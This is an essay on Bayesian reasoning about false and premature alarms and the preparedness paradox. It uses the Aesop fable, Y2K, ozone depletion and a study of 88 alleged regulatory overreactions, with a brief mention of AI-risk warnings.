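# False Alarms, the Preparedness Paradox and How to Update on Premature AI Warnings

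## What probability theory says about a warning that did not come true

To cry wolf is to raise a false alarm. The phrase comes from Aesop's fable about a shepherd boy who shouts that a wolf is among the sheep when there is none. The villagers run to help and find nothing. After this has happened two or three times, a wolf does come, but nobody responds to the boy's shouts and the flock dies. The boy had been lying, and the usual moral is that liars are not believed even when they tell the truth. Today the phrase usually doesn't imply a lie. People use it when somebody raised an alarm in good faith and no disaster followed, but that person is still disbelieved the next time.

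How much disbelief is justified depends on why nothing happened, and there are at least four possible reasons. The warning may have been a false alarm, where the danger did not exist or was far smaller than the warner said. It may have been premature, with a real danger arriving later than the warner said or implied. People may have prevented the disaster by acting on the warning. Or the warner may have correctly said that disaster had a small chance of happening, and the more likely outcome occurred.

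Warnings are especially hard to judge when the disaster was averted. If a health service contains an outbreak in its first week, there are no mass deaths, and the money spent on containment looks wasted. This is called the preparedness paradox. Successful preparation removes the visible evidence that it was needed, so the danger seems exaggerated. People have argued over whether this happened with the Y2K computer bug and the ozone layer. But someone whose warning was simply wrong can also claim that the precautions worked, so the paradox doesn't excuse every warning that did not come true.

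### Updating on a quiet outcome

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, puts numbers on all this. It is easiest to use with odds. A credence (degree of belief) of 50% is odds of 1 to 1, and a credence of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. The rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true. The absence of harm is therefore evidence against a warning only to the extent that this outcome was less probable if the warning was sound than if it was not.

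Suppose a listener is split evenly between believing that the warner's stated probability of disaster is correct and believing that the true probability was only 0.5%. The warner said 90%, and nothing happened. The probability of that outcome was 10% if the warner was right and 99.5% if the rival view was right. The likelihood ratio is 0.10/0.995, or about 0.1, so the listener's credence in the warner drops from 50% to about 9%. If the warner had said 5%, the ratio would be 0.95/0.995, or about 0.955, and credence would fall only to about 49%. It would take about fifty quiet outcomes after 5% warnings to lower the listener's credence as much as one after a 90% warning.

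A warner who keeps saying 5% while nothing happens does gradually lose credibility. After twenty independent quiet outcomes, the combined ratio is 0.955 to the twentieth power, or about 0.4, and credence in the "5%" warner is down to about 28%. One disaster at that point would multiply the odds by ten (0.05/0.005) and raise credence to about 80%. These figures depend on the outcomes being independent. If the twenty warnings all rest on one theory, so that the disasters would come together or not at all, twenty quiet outcomes provide little more evidence than one.

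*The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, a short piece of online fiction, turns the "5%" case into a story. The boy shouts that there is a 5% chance of a wolf. The villagers come, see no wolf, and conclude that his probabilities are wrong. On the second day some of them stay in bed. On the third day nobody comes, and the wolf eats everyone. The moral is that people should expect many false alarms before an improbable catastrophe, and that these are weak evidence against it. Two days without a wolf should have lowered an undecided villager's confidence in the boy's estimate only from 50% to about 48%.

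A reader of the parable made the good objection that it matters whether the boy reports a standing 5% risk each evening or shouts that a wolf is in the village whenever he puts the chance above 5%. Villagers who panic at the evening report have misunderstood him, but they may learn to ignore the shouting, as everybody does with oversensitive car alarms. The boy's private beliefs could be the same in both cases. But a bare "Wolf!" sounds like a claim that the chance is 90%, and when no wolf appears, listeners who took it that way will lose as much trust in him as if he had said 90%.

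A warning can change the outcome by prompting people to prepare. Suppose that a real hazard causes a disaster with 90% probability when nobody prepares, and that preparation prevents 95% of those disasters. If the hazard is not real, no disaster occurs. When people prepare, a real hazard causes a disaster only 4.5% of the time, so the probability of no disaster is 95.5%. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.955, and a 50% credence that the hazard is real falls to about 49%. When nobody prepares, the probability that a real hazard causes no disaster is only 10%, so the same credence falls to about 9%.

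A quiet year is therefore close to decisive evidence against the warning in a place that did not prepare, but almost no evidence in a place that did. A place or group that faced the same danger without taking the precaution is more informative than any argument about the places that prepared. If the preparation stops only half of the disasters, calm among the prepared lowers credence from 50% to about 35%, so anyone who invokes the preparedness paradox needs independent reason to think that the precautions worked. Even when more effective preparation leaves credence at 49%, that is still slightly lower than before, so the calm does not show that the warning was right.

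A third calculation accounts for timing. Suppose again that the listener starts at 50%, and that the danger, if real, will strike once in the next ten years and is equally likely to do so in any of them. The chance of disaster in the first year is 5%. If the danger is real, it had a 70% chance of not striking in the first three years, so after three years without disaster the likelihood ratio is 0.7 and the listener's credence falls to about 41%. But that 41% is now spread over seven years instead of ten, so the chance of disaster in the coming year rises to about 5.9%. The listener should therefore be less convinced that the danger exists but somewhat more worried about the coming year.

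This sounds like a contradiction, and people find it hard. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, worked out the general pattern for anything that may or may not turn up in one of a fixed number of places or times. If the starting credence is L, there are n equally likely slots, and i of them have proved empty, then:

credence that it will turn up at all = L(n − i) / (n − iL)

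chance that it is in the next slot = L / (n − iL)

Each empty slot lowers the probability that the object is in any of the slots and raises the probability that it is in the next one, unless the searcher began certain that it was there or certain that it was not. One of their examples is a house-to-house police search for an escaped prisoner. The officers are right to grow more alert at each door, even though it is becoming less likely that the prisoner is in the neighbourhood.

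Falk and colleagues also gave 61 students a problem in which a letter has an 80% chance of being in a desk with eight drawers. The students had to say how the chances change as one drawer after another turns out to be empty. Some questions asked about waiting for a late-night bus instead. A majority, 35, saw that the overall chance falls, and 27 saw that the chance for the next step rises. Only 12 saw both, and none gave a correct set of numbers. Many kept the overall chance fixed however many drawers were empty: "80%, and that's it!" People who stay just as sure of a prediction after every missed date make the same error. Other students kept the chance per drawer fixed at 10%, which makes the overall chance fall too fast. After seven empty drawers they put it at 10%, when the right figure is one in three. Sceptics who write off a danger after a few quiet years also lower their estimate too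 fast.

But the rise in next year's risk depends on the ten-year limit. Suppose the danger, if real, had a 10% chance of striking every year with no end date. After three quiet years, credence in the danger would fall to about 42%, and the chance of disaster in the fourth year would be 4.2%, down from 5% in the first. The absence of a disaster so far is a reason to think one is close only for someone who has committed to a date by which it will happen.

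### When a warning is worth answering

Credence alone does not settle what to do. Responding to a warning costs something, C, whether or not the danger is real. Ignoring it costs nothing if all is well and a loss, L, if it is not, which on average comes to the probability p times L. If responding prevents the loss, it is the cheaper course whenever pL is greater than C, that is, whenever

p > C / L

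Where a response would prevent only part of the loss, L stands for the part it saves.

*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies this rule, long familiar to weather forecasters, to the fable. Answering an alarm costs six villagers an hour's work each, at $10 an hour, and a wolf takes three sheep worth $200 each. The ratio of cost to loss is 60/600, or 0.1, so the boy should shout whenever he puts the chance of a wolf above 10%. If he does, his false alarm ratio (the share of warnings that no event follows) could be as high as 90%. The villagers stopped responding at about 67%, so on these figures they were partly at fault.

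Katja Grace, who studies AI risk, has made the same argument about alarms in general. If an attack would be a hundred times worse than guarding against one that never comes, she writes, up to ninety-nine false alarms are worth it. She was responding to several people who had asked her whether those who worry about AI safety had "cried wolf" over some earlier GPT model, one of OpenAI's language models. She knew of nobody who had, but she came to regret answering that way because it implied that a single unmet warning would have been a disgrace. If false alarms are treated as disgraceful, people who see a real risk keep quiet until they are sure, which defeats the purpose of having a lookout.

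Grace's ninety-nine is the average number of false alarms for each real wolf, for a warner whose 1% estimates are accurate. It does not mean that a listener should excuse ninety-nine false alarms in a row from a warner whose reliability is still unproven. Averaging over the two views, the listener split between "5%" and "0.5%" puts the chance of a wolf at 2.75% on the first alarm and at about 1.8% after twenty false ones. If the loss from a wolf is a hundred times the burden of answering an alarm, the threshold for answering is 1%, so the listener should still answer the twenty-first alarm. After forty-five false alarms the chance drops below 1%, and the listener may reasonably ignore the next one. Grace's rule still holds, but the listener has to lower the p it uses as false alarms accumulate.

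One reader of her essay correctly objected that the shepherd and his neighbours have different stakes in a warning. For the shepherd, the harm of a false alarm relative to a missed wolf may be 1 to 100, while for his neighbours, who own fewer of the sheep, it may be closer to 1 to 10. A twentieth alarm can then be worth raising for him but not worth answering for them, and if they stop coming, nobody will answer the twenty-first. At 1 to 10, a 2.75% chance of a wolf is too low to justify leaving home, so the neighbours can refuse without misjudging the odds. A warner who considers only the potential loss, and not the burden that responding puts on other people, will tend to think the public too slow to act.

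Roulston and Smith's solution is to state the probability and leave the decision to the listener. A forecaster who says only "take cover" assumes the same cost ratio for everybody, whereas "10%" lets the shepherd and the neighbours each apply their own. *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* (Bolton and Katok, 2018) provides some experimental support for this. In a laboratory cost-loss game, people's responses to bare recommendations fell more after false alarms, which is known as the cry-wolf effect, than their responses to stated probabilities did.

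Another of Grace's readers pointed out that if warners lose credit whenever a prediction fails, the safe course is to make predictions that cannot visibly fail, for instance by leaving out the date. A third replied that this doesn't help, because listeners start out treating vague predictors as useless and never have cause to revise that view. In the terms used above, an undated warning has a likelihood ratio close to 1 whatever happens in any given year, so the warner can neither lose nor gain much trust from it. That reply holds for listeners who track forecasters' records, but others may keep listening to a confident forecaster who gives no dates after they have stopped listening to a more exact one who got a date wrong.

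Grace notes that most low-probability warnings should come to nothing even when the warner is right, but that nobody wants to give an alarmist "plausible deniability for arbitrarily many alarms". She proposes collecting detailed records of what a person or movement predicted and scoring them to see whether the warner is calibrated, meaning that events they called 5% likely happen about 5% of the time.

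This is surely the right kind of remedy, but it works slowly for rare disasters. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who issues twenty independent 5% warnings has a 36% chance of seeing none of them come true, so twenty failed warnings in a row don't show that a forecaster is poorly calibrated. Records become informative much sooner if forecasters also predict likelier and nearer events, such as what will and will not happen by next year if the danger is growing as they say.

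### When trust is itself at stake

The analysis so far treats each alarm separately, with its own cost, possible loss and probability. Some of Grace's readers thought this left out the most important point: if people over-react to warnings that don't come true, a warner has a practical reason to stay silent about a modest risk and save credibility for a larger one. Others answered that people should stop over-reacting. Both can be right, and several researchers have tried to work out how much weight warners should give to preserving credibility while people still over-react.

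In their simplest case, Roulston and Smith assumed that the share of people who comply equals the probability at which forecasters issue warnings, so nine in ten comply if the threshold is 90% and one in ten if it is 10%. With forecasts spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and a response that costs little compared with the loss, the best threshold rises from near zero to about 58%. Britain's Met Office used 60% for its early warnings of severe weather, which is hard to justify under the plain cost-loss rule. But the result depends on an assumed link between false alarms and compliance, which Roulston and Smith call poorly understood, and it weakens where it would matter most. When confident forecasts are rare and the public is very intolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold cuts expected costs by less than 5%, because there are hardly any near-certain warnings to save credibility for.

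In that model, compliance is fixed. Sawada, Kanai and Kotani (2021), in *Socio-meteorology*, instead let trust rise and fall over a thousand simulated years of floods. A community's preparedness is half memory of past floods and half trust in the warning system. In the basic version, trust rises by 0.1 after a correctly forecast flood and falls by 0.1 after a false alarm or a missed flood. In one run, false alarms over about ten years reduced trust, and when a severe flood came twelve years later, it did more damage than in a version of the model without trust, even though forecasters had issued an accurate warning. Sawada and colleagues call this an "implicit cost" of false alarms. It persists even when they set the cost of responding to zero, so forecasters still have to hold back some of their weaker warnings to limit long-run damage.

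The effect is largest in well-protected societies, where floods are rare. Memory fades there, preparedness depends more on trust, and a warning system has few chances to regain trust by being right. Anyone who warns about rare catastrophes is in the same position. It is unclear how widely the conclusion applies, because the model assumes the cry-wolf effect and then traces its consequences. Sawada and colleagues acknowledge that data do not fully support their equation for trust. Their simulated public also loses the same amount of trust after every false alarm, whether the forecast probability was 30% or 90%, which the "5%" arithmetic shows to be a mistake. A public that heard the probabilities and updated on them would lose less trust.

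The villagers in these models react by formula, whereas *The Cry Wolf Effect in Evacuation* (Rigos, Mohlin and Ronchi, 2019) models a game in which both sides reason. An authority sees a signal, such as a smoke detector's, that is right only some of the time, and decides whether to order people out. The evacuee sees the order but not the signal, and decides whether to go. An authority that cares less than the evacuee about a lost day's work may want the building empty even when the detector shows nothing. It then issues some orders without evidence of a threat, and the evacuee, knowing this, obeys only part of the time. The result resembles the story of the shepherd and his neighbours, but here nobody has misjudged a probability, and obeying only part of the time is the evacuee's best response.

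Better detection repairs the damage. Once the detector's silence is a reliable enough sign of safety, the authority no longer wants to order an evacuation unless the detector has gone off, so every order is informative and the evacuee complies. Making orders more burdensome to issue has the same effect, because the authority will then give one only after a detection. Rigos and colleagues rightly call this approach wasteful, since the added burden does nothing except make orders credible. They also advise announcing drills in advance, because evacuees experience an unannounced drill as another false alarm.

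Unlike a wolf or a flood, a terrorist or hacker may take account of what the public believes. *Public Warnings in Counterterrorism Operations* (Bakshi and Pinker, 2018) models an attacker who postpones an attack because the public is on alert. The warning has worked, but the public sees no attack and concludes that it was a false alarm. This is the preparedness paradox with an adversary who can exploit it. The results also show how little carries over from one model to another. A higher price on evacuation orders makes them rarer and more credible, but a higher cost of issuing terrorism warnings can make them more frequent.

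In *Crying about a strategic wolf*, Kolb and Conitzer (2020) give the adversary a further motive, since it can delay an attack to discredit the expert who warns of it. The expert receives noisy private signs that an attack is feasible and wants to warn a decision maker without losing credibility. The adversary's delays increase warning fatigue, but they also give the expert less reason to exaggerate, because the expert knows that an exaggerated alarm will probably be followed by an embarrassing silence. Kolb and Conitzer show that the net effect can be to bring the interests of expert and decision maker closer together and leave both better off than if the adversary did not act strategically.

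## The histories of Y2K and the ozone layer

In the late 1990s, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars to stop computers failing on 1 January 2000. A decade earlier, governments had begun phasing out a family of useful chemicals to save the ozone layer. Neither disaster came, and people now cite both episodes, sometimes in arguments about AI, as either successful preparation or hysteria. To decide between these views, we have to work out what would have happened if nobody had acted. The main evidence for Y2K comes from countries and businesses that did less than others, while the main evidence for ozone comes from chemistry.

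### The two-digit year

Programmers in the 1960s and 1970s usually stored the year 1965 as "65". They left out the "19" because storage was expensive and data was often kept on punched cards with only 80 columns. Few expected their programs to still be running in 2000. But the shortcut causes errors in calculations that cross the century. A program comparing "00" with "99" treats 2000 as earlier than 1999, so it would classify a medicine that expires in 2000 as long out of date.

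In *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, the computer scientist Martyn Thomas (2017) gives examples of date errors from well before 2000. In 1992, a 104-year-old American woman received an invitation to join a class of four-year-olds because her birth year was recorded as "88".

Software had always had bugs, but the Y2K bug could make many systems fail at the same time. People feared losing power, water and the money in their bank accounts. Much of the worry was about embedded systems, the small computers inside lifts, production lines and other equipment. A British government campaign told businesses in 1998 that there were about 7 billion of these worldwide and that around 5% failed when tested. Some people expected one failure to cause another until the economy stopped functioning, and a minority stored water and canned food.

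### The case that preparation worked

*Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, came out eight weeks after the date change with the subtitle "Crisis Averted". It put American spending at about $100 billion, including $8.5 billion by the federal government. Other estimates ran as high as $225 billion. Hundreds of computer problems had come to light since New Year, including late Medicare payments, double-billing by credit card companies and trouble with a spy satellite system, but none had caused serious disruption. The true number was certainly higher, because nobody had a reason to publicise a fault they had fixed. Officially, 32 countries reported no incidents, although reliable news services had reported incidents in many of them.

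The committee judged the effort "justified" because the evidence available in 1998 and early 1999 made the risks of doing less look too dire. That judgement could be correct even if the danger later proved small, so it doesn't show that a disaster would have happened without the effort. The committee was also judging a campaign it had helped to lead, through 35 hearings and hundreds of letters urging people to act.

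Thomas gives more direct evidence by describing faults that engineers found and fixed. He led the consultancy Deloitte's international Y2K work and audited the programme of Britain's air traffic control service, so he saw much of the work first-hand but also had a stake in how it was judged. In mid-1998, he says, a Swedish utility set the clocks in a nuclear reactor's computers to 1 January 2000, and the computers shut the reactor down. Chrysler ran the same test at an assembly plant, and the security system stopped anyone from entering or leaving. Britain's Ministry of Defence found that its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles would not have fired. BP's exploration arm told the consultants that one error found on its oil platforms justified the cost of its whole programme.

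Tests like these are good evidence of what an unrepaired system did when its clock reached 2000, but weaker evidence of how bad the consequences would have been. A reactor that shuts itself down has failed safely, and a car factory can override its locks. These are also the memorable cases. When the food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers, it found that about 10% used dates and that 4% of those had a fault, or roughly three controllers. Kraft classed all 832 as critical because a faulty controller could undercook food, so it had to check them all to find the three. That can fairly be called a success, but it is also fair to ask how many other companies needed to do the same.

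The worst failure Thomas describes after the date change was one the repairs had missed. In January 2000, software used in nine British hospitals began to miscalculate the ages of pregnant women. More than 150 women received wrong test results, and some at high risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome were told they needed no further tests. The error was discovered only when a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of babies with the condition. Fixing a system only after it fails is a poor policy when nobody can see the failure.

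### The case that most of the money was wasted

In *The Y2K scare*, the Australian economist John Quiggin (2005) argues that most organisations should have followed that policy, known as "fix on failure". He makes an exception for mission-critical systems that have to work continuously, such as an aircraft's navigation. He had taken this position beforehand, in a September 1999 newspaper article headed "Y2K bug may never bite".

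Quiggin's most striking evidence comes from abroad. Italy was reputed to be the least prepared rich country. Its official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and Italians repaired only critical systems. Eastern Europe and most poorer countries, by his account, almost entirely ignored the problem. British advisers told travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around New Year, and the American and Australian governments planned to evacuate non-essential embassy staff from some countries. Yet hardly anything happened when the date changed. Thomas's long list of failures includes some in Europe, such as Italian courthouse computers that got prisoners' dates wrong by 100 years, but these were nuisances.

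Small businesses offer a similar comparison within the English-speaking countries. The United States had more than 23 million, and surveys had suggested that many were not ready, yet they reopened in January with few reported problems. The President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, which coordinated the American effort, replied that firms don't report problems they fix quickly. It added that over 70% of companies in surveys had already had Y2K glitches before the date change, almost all without the public noticing. Quiggin took this as a concession. If he was right, most small firms fixed their systems only when they failed, and that approach worked.

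Quiggin also argued that people could have judged the severity of the problem months in advance. Many organisations began their 2000 fiscal year during 1999, so their accounting systems had to handle the new date early. The consultancy Gartner expected 35% of all Y2K failures to occur in 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. No critical system failures were reported in 1999, and he concluded that the best estimate for 2000 was also zero.

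This goes a little too far. Suppose ten independent critical failures were expected in total, with 35% of them due in 1999. The chance of seeing none that year would be about 3%. If only three were expected, the chance would be about 35%. A quiet 1999 was therefore strong evidence against a wave of critical failures but not against a handful. It was also weak evidence about embedded chips, because Gartner projected that their failures would spike at the date change.

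The warning about embedded chips, though, was mostly a false alarm. The Senate committee reported that in late 1998 and early 1999 experts had projected that 2–3% of the chips would fail. Analysis of tests in the last quarter of 1999 cut the expected rate to 0.001%. For 7 billion devices, that reduced the expected number of failures from at least 140 million to about 70,000. The committee listed this finding separately from the repair work as a reason for the calm. Testing had exposed the false alarm before midnight on 31 December, but only after most of the money had been spent.

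Quiggin thinks so few officials objected because of their incentives. Anyone who argued for fixing systems only when they failed would gain little if nothing went wrong, and would be blamed and perhaps sued if something did. Recommending that everything be checked was safe either way, because the checks could be credited for any calm. He thinks the threat of lawsuits also helps explain why the panic was mostly confined to English-speaking countries, since that threat is greatest in the United States and considerable in the others. There was little scrutiny afterwards either. Australia spent an estimated A$12 billion, and its government's 17-page report on the programme did not try to compare costs and benefits.

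### How unprepared was Italy?

Calm is close to decisive evidence against a warning only in places that took no precautions, so Quiggin's comparison depends on how little the quiet countries did. The Senate committee admitted that it found the calm abroad "somewhat surprising" and offered four explanations:

- Americans had poor information about how far other countries depended on computers and how ready they were.
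- Countries that started late did more repairs in the last two months of 1999 than anyone had realised, using methods that the early starters had worked out. Some simply set their computers' clocks back.
- Multinational companies fixed their foreign operations and influenced the countries around them.
- Where it was too late for repairs, contingency plans worked. Companies switched to manual operation or kept extra staff on standby.

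Some evidence supports the story of a late rush. About 120 countries sent delegates to the United Nations' first Y2K meeting in December 1998, and John Koskinen, who ran the American programme, thought probably half of them weren't sure why they were there. More than 170 countries attended a meeting in June 1999, and by then nearly all had begun a serious national effort. Latecomers also paid much less. According to Thomas, repairing a line of business code cost $1 to $2 in 1996 but eventually only a few pennies, because automated tools had improved so much.

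Thomas also reproduces spending estimates that suggest Italy did more about Y2K than its reputation implies. Italians spent about $2.5 billion on Y2K in 1999, or $97 per telephone line, compared with $195 in the United States. Telephone lines are a proxy for the number of digital systems, which nobody had counted. The gap over the whole decade was probably wider, since Americans had started earlier. Still, Italy spent at half the American rate in a year when each dollar bought more repairs, which is more than the "little or nothing" Quiggin used to describe the countries of Europe.

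Quiggin disputes such explanations. Some officials suggested that the quiet countries were less technically advanced and so less vulnerable. He accepts that this might be true of very poor countries but calls it absurd for Italy. He adds that the usual account of Y2K implied that old mainframe systems were the most dangerous, so countries with older computers should have suffered more. He also argues that the quiet countries couldn't have relied on borrowed fixes if, as the official programmes assumed, somebody had to check vast numbers of individual devices. He asks why Australia didn't borrow fixes too, if that worked.

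That last question is a good one for Australia but not for the United States, because someone had to pay for the tools before others could borrow them. Quiggin's point about individual devices also works better for chips than for software, where one supplier's corrected version could protect customers in every country. The committee's point about contingency plans supports Quiggin's argument, though, because keeping staff on standby to fix whatever breaks is very close to fixing on failure.

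Italy prepared late, cheaply and mainly where it mattered most, roughly as Quiggin recommended for everybody. The fact that it had few problems at New Year is therefore fairly good evidence that a much smaller programme would have been enough, but only weak evidence that the bug was harmless.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. No serious commentator disputes that the fault was real, and few dispute that repairing critical systems was worth the money. Quiggin's *Y2K*, a blog post written 25 years after the event, drew replies from programmers who had found serious faults, including one who had worked on hospital laboratory systems. Quiggin agreed that the repairs had been a success for large organisations with such systems. His complaint was about everything else. For example, a government body on whose board he sat was advised to check even its microwave ovens, though it had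 no date-critical systems.

People still dispute whether the whole sum was needed, and it probably was not. Thomas himself grants that suppliers, consultants and headline seekers exaggerated the threat, although he thinks some exaggeration was necessary to get people's attention. Nobody did a serious evaluation at the time, so it is impossible to say how much of the money was wasted. Some of it paid for new equipment that organisations would have bought a few years later anyway. The programmers who warned that old business software would make calculation errors deserve more trust as a result, while the people who predicted mass chip failures and chaos in Italy deserve less.

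### A warning from chemistry

The ozone layer is a region of the stratosphere, the part of the atmosphere above the weather, that absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy it. CFCs are so stable that they survive long enough for air currents to carry them into the stratosphere. There ultraviolet light breaks them up and frees chlorine atoms, which attack ozone (O₃) in two steps:

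Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged and can start again, so a small amount of chlorine can destroy a great deal of ozone.

When Molina and Rowland published, nobody had observed any such loss. In 1985 scientists reported a "hole" over Antarctica, a severe thinning of the ozone layer that recurs every southern spring. Their 1974 theory had not predicted it. According to AAPG, the American petroleum geologists' association, the atmospheric chemist Susan Solomon explained the hole by leading expeditions to Antarctica in 1986 and 1987. Clouds form in the extremely cold stratosphere there, and compounds from CFCs react on the cloud particles and go on to destroy ozone. The danger was real, and over Antarctica it was worse than Molina and Rowland had warned. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out CFCs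 and similar substances, on 16 September 1987, and every country has since ratified it.

Because every country took part, there was no unregulated world to compare with this one, so atmospheric scientists simulated one. In *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009) modeled a "world avoided" in which nobody regulated ozone-depleting substances and production grew by 3% a year. That world had lost 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. The polar holes lasted all year. Ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics held steady until about 2053, then fell to almost nothing within five years, because the air there had cooled enough for the chemistry of the Antarctic hole to begin. By 2060 the strength of sunburning radiation in the northern mid-latitude summer had more than doubled.

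All-geo's *It's official* points out that the simulation leaves out the sea-surface warming that the extra CFCs, themselves powerful greenhouse gases, would have caused. The simulation also leaves out the chemical effects of more ultraviolet light reaching the lower atmosphere. A bigger weakness is its assumption that manufacturers would go on increasing production for decades while the ozone layer disappeared. Governments would surely have acted at some point, even without the treaty. The figure for 2065 is best read as what would happen if nobody ever responded, and the 17% by 2020 as the more realistic measure of what the treaty prevented.

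### Did the problem just fade from view?

The ozone layer gets far less attention than it did around 1990. A problem can leave the news because it was imaginary or because people dealt with it. In 2022 Matt Walsh, an American conservative commentator, complained on Twitter that people had been told for years to panic about the hole in the ozone layer, and that everybody then suddenly stopped talking about it. He implied that the danger had never amounted to much. In this case, we can use measurements to check which explanation is right.

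The hole has not gone away. NOAA (2026), the US agency that monitors it with NASA, found that this year's was the seventh largest in 48 years of records. It averaged 25 million square kilometres at the height of the season, more than twice the area of the United States. The cause was an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of winds that traps cold air over Antarctica. Paul Newman, who led the "world avoided" study, estimated that the hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles (roughly 10–20%) larger if ozone-destroying chemicals were as abundant as they were at their peak in 2000.

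The 2025 hole was much weaker than the 2026 one. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO, 2026) ranked it as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, with a maximum ozone deficit more than 25% below the 1990–2010 average. Weather changes the hole too much from year to year for any single year to show whether the ozone layer is recovering.

Levels of ozone-depleting chemicals are steadier. According to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, their level in the Antarctic stratosphere has fallen by about a third since 2000, relative to the level before the hole appeared. *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone* (Wang, Solomon and colleagues, 2025) used a method from climate science to connect that fall with changes in ozone. Different causes change ozone in different months and at different heights. The researchers worked out the patterns that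 falling levels of CFCs and similar substances, and greenhouse gases, should each produce, then compared them with the observed changes and with the climate's natural variation.

The observed pattern matched the one expected from a decline in ozone-depleting substances. MIT News described the study as the first to show with high statistical confidence that the cut in those substances is the main reason for the recovery. In Wang's summary, *Detection and attribution in stratospheric ozone recovery*, the 95% confidence reported with the result applies to the narrower claim that natural variation alone did not produce the pattern.

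Recovery is slow because CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades. The official 2022 assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if current policies continue. Only the executive summary of the new assessment, *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), has been published so far, and the full report is due at the end of the year. *Repair delayed* (2026), in the Indian magazine Down To Earth, covers research suggesting that space debris and leaks of ozone-depleting chemicals used as industrial raw materials could delay full recovery by up to a decade. Walsh's version, in which everybody lost interest and nothing followed, is hard to reconcile with this evidence.

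### Why ozone is the clearer case

The ozone case is the stronger one, even though only Y2K has a less prepared country, Italy, for comparison. Comparing countries works only if they differ mainly in how well they prepared, and Italy and the United States also differed in how many computers they had, how old and how interconnected these were, when repairs began and how much each repair cost. There is also no general law for how much harm a given number of unrepaired programs will do. That depends on which programs they are, and on whether somebody nearby can restart the machine or carry on with pen and paper.

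Chemists can measure how fast chlorine reacts with ozone in a laboratory, and the same rates apply over Antarctica and in a simulation of 2065 in which nobody signed a treaty. Scientists can also check each step separately: how much chlorine is in the stratosphere, whether ozone disappears where and when the chlorine is active, and whether it recovers as the chlorine declines. They can repeat these checks every Antarctic spring, whereas the computers of 1999 went through their date change only once, after most of the important ones had been repaired.

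## What counts and measurements of false alarms show

Y2K and the ozone layer are only two cases, and someone could have picked others to support a different conclusion. One remedy is to collect many alleged overreactions and check how many really were overreactions. *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) did this for 88 cases, including the ozone layer, in which critics had accused governments of regulating a danger that was trivial or did not exist.

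### Eighty-eight alleged overreactions

Hansen and colleagues wanted to test a common complaint about the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should act against a serious possible danger before the proof is complete. Critics say that it leads to a great many false alarms. To count as a "regulatory false positive", a case had to meet two conditions. Regulators must have suspected a risk and taken measures against it, such as a ban or a compulsory label. Later evidence must also have given at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the suspected risk was absent. Four cases qualified:

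- **Southern corn leaf blight.** In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture decided on extra corn planting because it expected a crop disease to ruin much of the harvest. The blight came back but did far less damage than the year before.
- **Swine flu.** In 1976 the US government set out to vaccinate the whole population against an epidemic that never came.
- **Saccharin.** In 1977 the United States required warning labels on this sweetener because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Most scientists now agree that it does not do so in humans.
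- **Food irradiation.** American regulators were slow to let companies kill germs in food with radiation, although reviews found the food safe to eat.

A later chapter for the European Environment Agency, by Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013), lists how they classed every case. The totals are:

| Class | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
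| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

Four out of 88 is about 5%, but that figure depends heavily on the 32 undecided cases. Without them it is 4 out of 56, or 7%. If all of them eventually prove to be false alarms, it is 36 out of 88, or 41%. The true figure is probably well inside that range, but the study doesn't show where. A false alarm can stay undecided for decades because safety is hard to prove. According to the chapter, the World Health Organization's cancer agency had put only one substance in its "probably not carcinogenic" class.

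The definition also suits a study of regulation better than a study of warnings. The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism was a clear false alarm, and it frightened many British parents out of vaccinating their children. It is not among the four false alarms because no government restricted the vaccine. If all eleven unregulated alarms were false, the share of false alarms among the decided cases would rise to 15 out of 56, or 27%.

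Louis Anthony Cox, a risk analyst, argued in *Regulatory False Positives* (Cox, 2007) that Hansen and colleagues had labelled highly uncertain risks as "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm. He said they treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values and ambiguous statistical associations as proven causes. He concluded that under such criteria, even a nonexistent risk could count as real, which might explain why they found so few false positives.

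Cox has a point, but it applies to some of the 28 cases more than others. They include the harm from PCBs and the link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer, which are not in serious doubt, as well as the flavour enhancer monosodium glutamate, for which the evidence of harm is much weaker. Hansen and Tickner acknowledged in 2013 that their classification was partly subjective and that other researchers might get a different number, but they remained confident that genuine false positives were rare.

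They also concluded that false positives are "few and far between" compared with false negatives, which are real dangers that authorities ignored. Their evidence does not support this comparison. The 88 cases are a collection of accusations, mostly from a handful of critics, so the 5% is the share of accusations that held up, not the share of precautionary measures that were unnecessary. The agency also chose its examples of ignored dangers because somebody had ignored them. To compare the two kinds of error, researchers would need to follow up all the warnings from some period, including forgotten ones.

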